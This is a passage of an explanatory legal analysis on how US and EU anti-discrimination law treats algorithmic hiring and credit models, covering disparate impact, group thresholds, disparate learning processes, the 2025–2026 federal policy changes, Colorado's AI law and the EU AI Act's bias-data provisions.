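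Courts scrutinize rules that differ by sex less strictly than rules that differ by race, and they sometimes accept improved accuracy as a reason for using sex. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant argued that Wisconsin had denied him due process by using COMPAS scores that took his sex into account. The state's Supreme Court disagreed, partly because including sex made the scores more accurate.

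Universities lost most of their freedom to consider race in admissions in 2023, when the Supreme Court ruled against Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Harvard is private, but it was bound by Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids racial discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. Title VI doesn't govern most hiring, but Justice Neil Gorsuch argued in a separate opinion that the similar wording of Title VII, which covers employment, means the same thing.

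### When a single cut-off needs a justification

A single cut-off avoids these problems but can lead to a disparate-impact claim. The disparate-impact doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The power company required workers to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. These requirements excluded black workers disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The Supreme Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. The remedies are weaker than those for disparate treatment, since workers who prove only disparate impact cannot get damages, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

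In the hiring case, the best single cut-off clearly fails the 80% guideline. The employer could easily show that the test is job-related, so the rejected applicants would have to identify a less discriminatory alternative.

The optimality results make such an alternative hard to find. If the employer already uses the best blind rule, other blind rules with the same features are generally less accurate, and the 1991 ban rules out separate cut-offs. A second test would widen the gap in hiring rates. The applicants have a better chance if the employer's model is poor or its test measures one group badly. In the earlier example where the test was no better than a coin toss for group b, a work trial removed the gap and reduced the error, so it would be a strong alternative if it didn't cost much more.

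In *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026) expect this difficulty to grow. Many of the barriers that civil-rights lawyers first challenged caused both mistakes and disparities, so removing them reduced both. But a highly accurate model can still select groups at different rates, because the outcome it predicts differs between them. Banks and colleagues add that a model can narrow one disparity while widening another, and that the doctrine gives courts little guidance on weighing the two. A court that looks only at selection rates would miss a change that leaves qualified members of one group worse off.

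Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, are more optimistic and argue that the doctrine fits algorithms better than human decision-makers. Plaintiffs must identify a particular practice, which is hard when many people make the decisions. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), workers failed to bring a nationwide class action because thousands of managers had each decided pay and promotion themselves. A model, by contrast, is a single practice, and an expert can rerun it on the same applicants with a different feature or cut-off. In 2025 a federal court let a nationwide action against the software company Workday go ahead on a preliminary basis, describing its AI recommendation system as a "unified policy". Kim and Eisler think the main obstacle is that plaintiffs seldom have the data they need.

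### Using the group only in training

A DLP applies the same formula to everybody, so the ban on different cut-off scores doesn't fit it well. The general ban on disparate treatment is a bigger problem, because the employer chooses the formula partly for its effect on different groups.

The leading case is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters a promotion exam, and white candidates did better than black candidates. The city feared a disparate-impact suit, so it discarded the results and promoted nobody. White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued, and the Supreme Court ruled that the city had committed disparate treatment. An employer may take such a step only if it has a strong basis in evidence for thinking that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

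Banks and colleagues apply this to an employer who finds a racial gap in a screening model and retrains it on reweighted data, or switches to a less accurate model with a smaller gap. They think a court could treat either step as discrimination under the reasoning of *Ricci*. They also mention a narrower reading. The firefighters had studied for months, and the city changed its plans only after the examination. The Court said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. A developer who adjusts a model before anyone applies is more like a test designer than like the city of New Haven.

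Pauline Kim, a law professor whose work Lipton and colleagues cited, holds a similar view. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017), she argued that *Ricci* leaves employers free to check a model for bias and revise it for future applicants. In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), she criticised other scholars for going straight to whether such methods are justified affirmative action. She argued that lawyers should first ask whether a particular method discriminates against anyone, and she thinks many do not. For example, replacing a test that underrates group b takes the group into account without giving its members an advantage their qualifications don't support.

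That argument is weaker for a DLP that equalises hiring rates between groups with different base rates, because many qualified members of group a lose jobs so that the rates are equal.

Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, expect courts to treat most algorithmic fairness methods as affirmative action. They see a better legal basis in cases on government contracts, which have allowed explicit racial adjustments to remedy an institution's own past discrimination. The adjustment has to match the harm the institution caused. If a public employer's managers had wrongly given bad appraisals to 60% of group b's qualified trainees, this approach might support correcting the records. It would not support equal hiring rates if the groups differed because of schooling for which the employer was not responsible.

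*Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (Bent, 2020) concluded that both Title VII and the Constitution leave room for race-aware design. For employers, the main support comes from Supreme Court decisions of 1979 and 1987 that allowed some voluntary affirmative-action plans. Those decisions still stand, but the Harvard ruling has made them less secure. Hellman's argument about housing stability goes further in one respect by allowing some models to use race when making a decision.

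Accepting a DLP's lower accuracy makes sense only where the law allows DLPs but prohibits group thresholds. Where both are lawful, an employer is better off with group thresholds because they are more accurate.

### The federal position since 2025

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as they could. In December the Justice Department repealed the disparate-impact part of its Title VI rules. Only the government could enforce that part, because the Supreme Court had barred private disparate-impact suits under Title VI in 2001.

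In *Callais*, decided on 29 April 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the Voting Rights Act did not require Louisiana to create a second congressional district with a black majority, and that drawing the district was unconstitutional. Louisiana had created it after a federal court found that the state's previous map probably violated the Act. Congress had amended the Act in 1982 to cover discriminatory results, but the Court now requires a "strong inference" of intentional discrimination. A challenger must offer an alternative map that serves all of the state's legitimate aims just as well, drawn without using race as a criterion.

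Five weeks later, the Supreme Court issued *Allen v. Milligan* (2026), an unsigned order that let Alabama use its chosen congressional map while the case continued. The majority referred to "our colorblind Constitution". According to Banks and colleagues, no majority had approved that phrase before.

On 9 June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel extended this reasoning to employment in an opinion for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concludes that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers towards decisions based on race.

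In a passage that doesn't mention DLPs, the Office of Legal Counsel considers race-neutral measures to be intentional discrimination if their purpose is to change racial balance, with the group that is "balanced down" as the victims. This would cover a DLP that equalises hiring rates by race, because it is a race-neutral rule with that purpose. It would also cover a model that an employer chooses for its smaller racial gap.

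Oddly, this means that two rules with the same inputs can be treated differently. Suppose an employer's model uses applicants' addresses to predict job performance, and the addresses largely reveal race. Banks and colleagues think courts would probably not say the model classifies anyone by race. But if the employer used the same addresses to narrow a racial gap, the Office of Legal Counsel would call it intentional discrimination.

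The legal support for this position is mixed. The opinion relies partly on *Callais*, where the state had deliberately created a majority-black district, and partly on a 2024 dissent by Justice Alito. The dissent concerned Thomas Jefferson High School, a selective public school in Virginia that had dropped its entrance test and reserved places for top pupils from each middle school. An appeals court upheld the policy even though it reduced Asian American pupils' share of places, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. In 2015 a majority of the Court also said that housing authorities may pursue diversity with race-neutral tools, but only two of the five justices in that majority were still serving in June 2026. The Harvard ruling supports the government more, since the Court warned universities there not to do indirectly what they may not do directly.

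The Office of Legal Counsel would also make disparate-impact claims much harder to win. It presumes that tests and similar requirements are job-related, and it requires plaintiffs to prove that an alternative would be equally effective, including in cost. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins. Few of the alternatives that researchers have found would meet this standard. Gillis and colleagues found one in FICO's credit records that greatly narrowed the gap between groups, but even that one had slightly higher error rates on new data.

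*Callais* could make searches for alternatives harder still. If courts applied its rule on drawing electoral maps to hiring models, the rule might bar a plaintiff's expert from using race when searching for an alternative, even though every such search needs group data to measure the gap.

The opinion also puts employers in an awkward position. Refusing an equally effective alternative with a smaller racial gap can suggest an intent to discriminate, but adopting it to shrink the gap may itself be discrimination, on the view that changing racial balance is an unlawful purpose. An employer would be safest if it could point to some other advantage of the new model.

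These legal sources have very different force:

| Source | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|
| Title VII, including the ban on different cut-off scores | Employers and courts, unless Congress amends it or a court finds part of it unconstitutional |
| *Griggs* and *Ricci* | Lower courts, unless the Supreme Court or Congress changes the rule |
| *Callais* | Lower courts in voting cases, though its reasoning may spread |
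| *Allen v. Milligan* | The parties, while the appeal continues |
| The 2025 executive order | Federal agencies |
| The December 2025 Title VI rule | The Justice Department, when it enforces Title VI |
| The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion | The executive branch, until a later administration reverses it |

Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII, and courts can reject the government's reading. The Supreme Court has not decided whether training a disparate learning process (DLP) is disparate treatment.

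An employer could face lawsuits from members of group b over a single cut-off, or from members of group a over a DLP. The Supreme Court held in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) that people from majority groups don't need extra evidence to bring a disparate-treatment claim. The government has also begun bringing such cases. Gibson Dunn's *DEI Task Force Update (May 6, 2026)* describes an EEOC suit alleging that the New York Times's goals for race and sex representation influenced its decision not to promote a white man. The newspaper denies this.

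### Credit

Most lenders could not openly apply racial thresholds even if the law allowed them, because federal rules generally forbid asking applicants about race. Home loans are the main exception. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act does permit a kind of group-aware rule for age. A statistically sound credit-scoring system may use an applicant's age, as long as age does not count against people aged 62 or over.

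For almost 50 years Regulation B, which implements the Act, also recognised disparate impact under the name "effects test". NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* traces the wording to 1977. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted its proposal without changes. In June the Office of Legal Counsel concluded in a second opinion that the Act itself creates no disparate-impact liability.

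The change gives lenders less legal reason to search for less discriminatory models. Previously, a lender risked a disparate-impact claim if it ignored an equally good model with a smaller gap between groups. That risk remains for home loans, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. It may remain for other loans, since borrowers can still ask courts to read the credit statute differently. It is unclear whether courts will agree with the agency, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*.

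The same rule restricts special purpose credit programmes, through which lenders offer credit to disadvantaged groups. These programmes were one of the few cases where American law let lenders openly consider group membership. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, which had prevented lenders from avoiding black neighbourhoods when they opened branches or advertised.

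On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations challenged all three changes in federal court. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs, announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). The case could test the agency's claim that the Act never covered disparate impact.

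### Colorado's AI law

In 2024, Colorado passed a discrimination law aimed at AI. It required developers to reduce the risk of "algorithmic discrimination", which included unlawful differences in impact as well as in treatment. The AI company xAI sued in April 2026, arguing among other things that the law compelled speech and was too vague. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side and, according to Gibson Dunn, argued that the law violated equal protection by forcing developers to change their models' outputs in ways that discriminated by race and sex.

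This argument extends the logic of *Ricci*. If a company discriminates when it adjusts a model to narrow a racial gap, then a state that requires the adjustment is requiring discrimination. A ruling that accepted this argument would threaten any law that requires companies to reduce disparate impact, including laws that don't mention DLPs or thresholds.

No court has ruled on it. According to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*, on 27 April a magistrate judge approved a pause that the parties had agreed to. Colorado would not enforce the law until 14 days after a decision on xAI's request for an injunction, and xAI would wait to file its main request until the state had finished writing the detailed rules.

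Colorado then repealed the law and replaced it on 14 May, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops many of the original risk-management duties and focuses on telling consumers about automated decisions (Shook, Hardy & Bacon, *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*). EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* suggests that the change may leave xAI with little or nothing to challenge. But the suit was still open in early October, when Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) reported that enforcement remained suspended and that the state would hold a hearing on its new rules on 26 October.

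### European law

EU law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a characteristic such as race or sex. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts members of a group at a particular disadvantage. A company can justify such a rule by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Direct discrimination is generally unlawful outside specific exceptions, and the victim doesn't have to prove intent.

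The best-known ruling on accurate group-aware rules concerns insurance. An EU directive had let member states allow different prices for men and women where reliable data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer organisation, challenged this exemption. In 2011 the Court of Justice struck it down, with effect from 21 December 2012, because an exemption with no time limit conflicted with the directive's aim of equal treatment. Insurers could no longer charge women less for car insurance merely because women have fewer accidents on average. As in *Manhart*, accurate statistics did not make the rule lawful.

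Group thresholds that equalise hiring rates would also face legal problems. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the Court of Justice rejected a Swedish rule that gave university posts to sufficiently qualified women ahead of better-qualified men. Employers may sometimes favour an under-represented sex when candidates are roughly equally qualified, provided they still assess each candidate's circumstances. The thresholds in the hiring case do much more than break ties between similar candidates.

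Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that lawyers too readily classify biased algorithms as indirect discrimination, which companies can justify. They draw on cases about proxies, such as *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990). An English council offered free swimming to people who had reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. A 61-year-old man had to pay while his wife, also 61, swam for free. The House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination, although the council only wanted to help pensioners.

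A model can find such a proxy even if no one intends it to. If applicants' addresses fully reveal their group, a rule that uses address could be direct discrimination under European law, even if its designer cared only about accuracy. If addresses reveal group less reliably, a court would be more likely to treat the rule as indirect discrimination. European courts would therefore have reason to examine how well a DLP's features reveal group membership, whereas the American dispute is mainly about why the employer trained the DLP.

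The EU's AI Act deals with a different problem, which is how to get the data needed to find bias. European data-protection law tightly restricts the use of information on race, religion, health and sexual orientation, though not on sex or age. The Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems use such information where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include many tools for hiring and credit scoring. The provider must show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. It must also limit access, keep the data from other organisations and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

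In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and to organisations that use AI as well as those that build it. The proposal was part of a package of amendments that the EU adopted in revised form in 2026. Permission to use data on race to correct bias makes it easier to train a DLP, but an employer who uses the resulting rule still has to comply with the law on direct and indirect discrimination.
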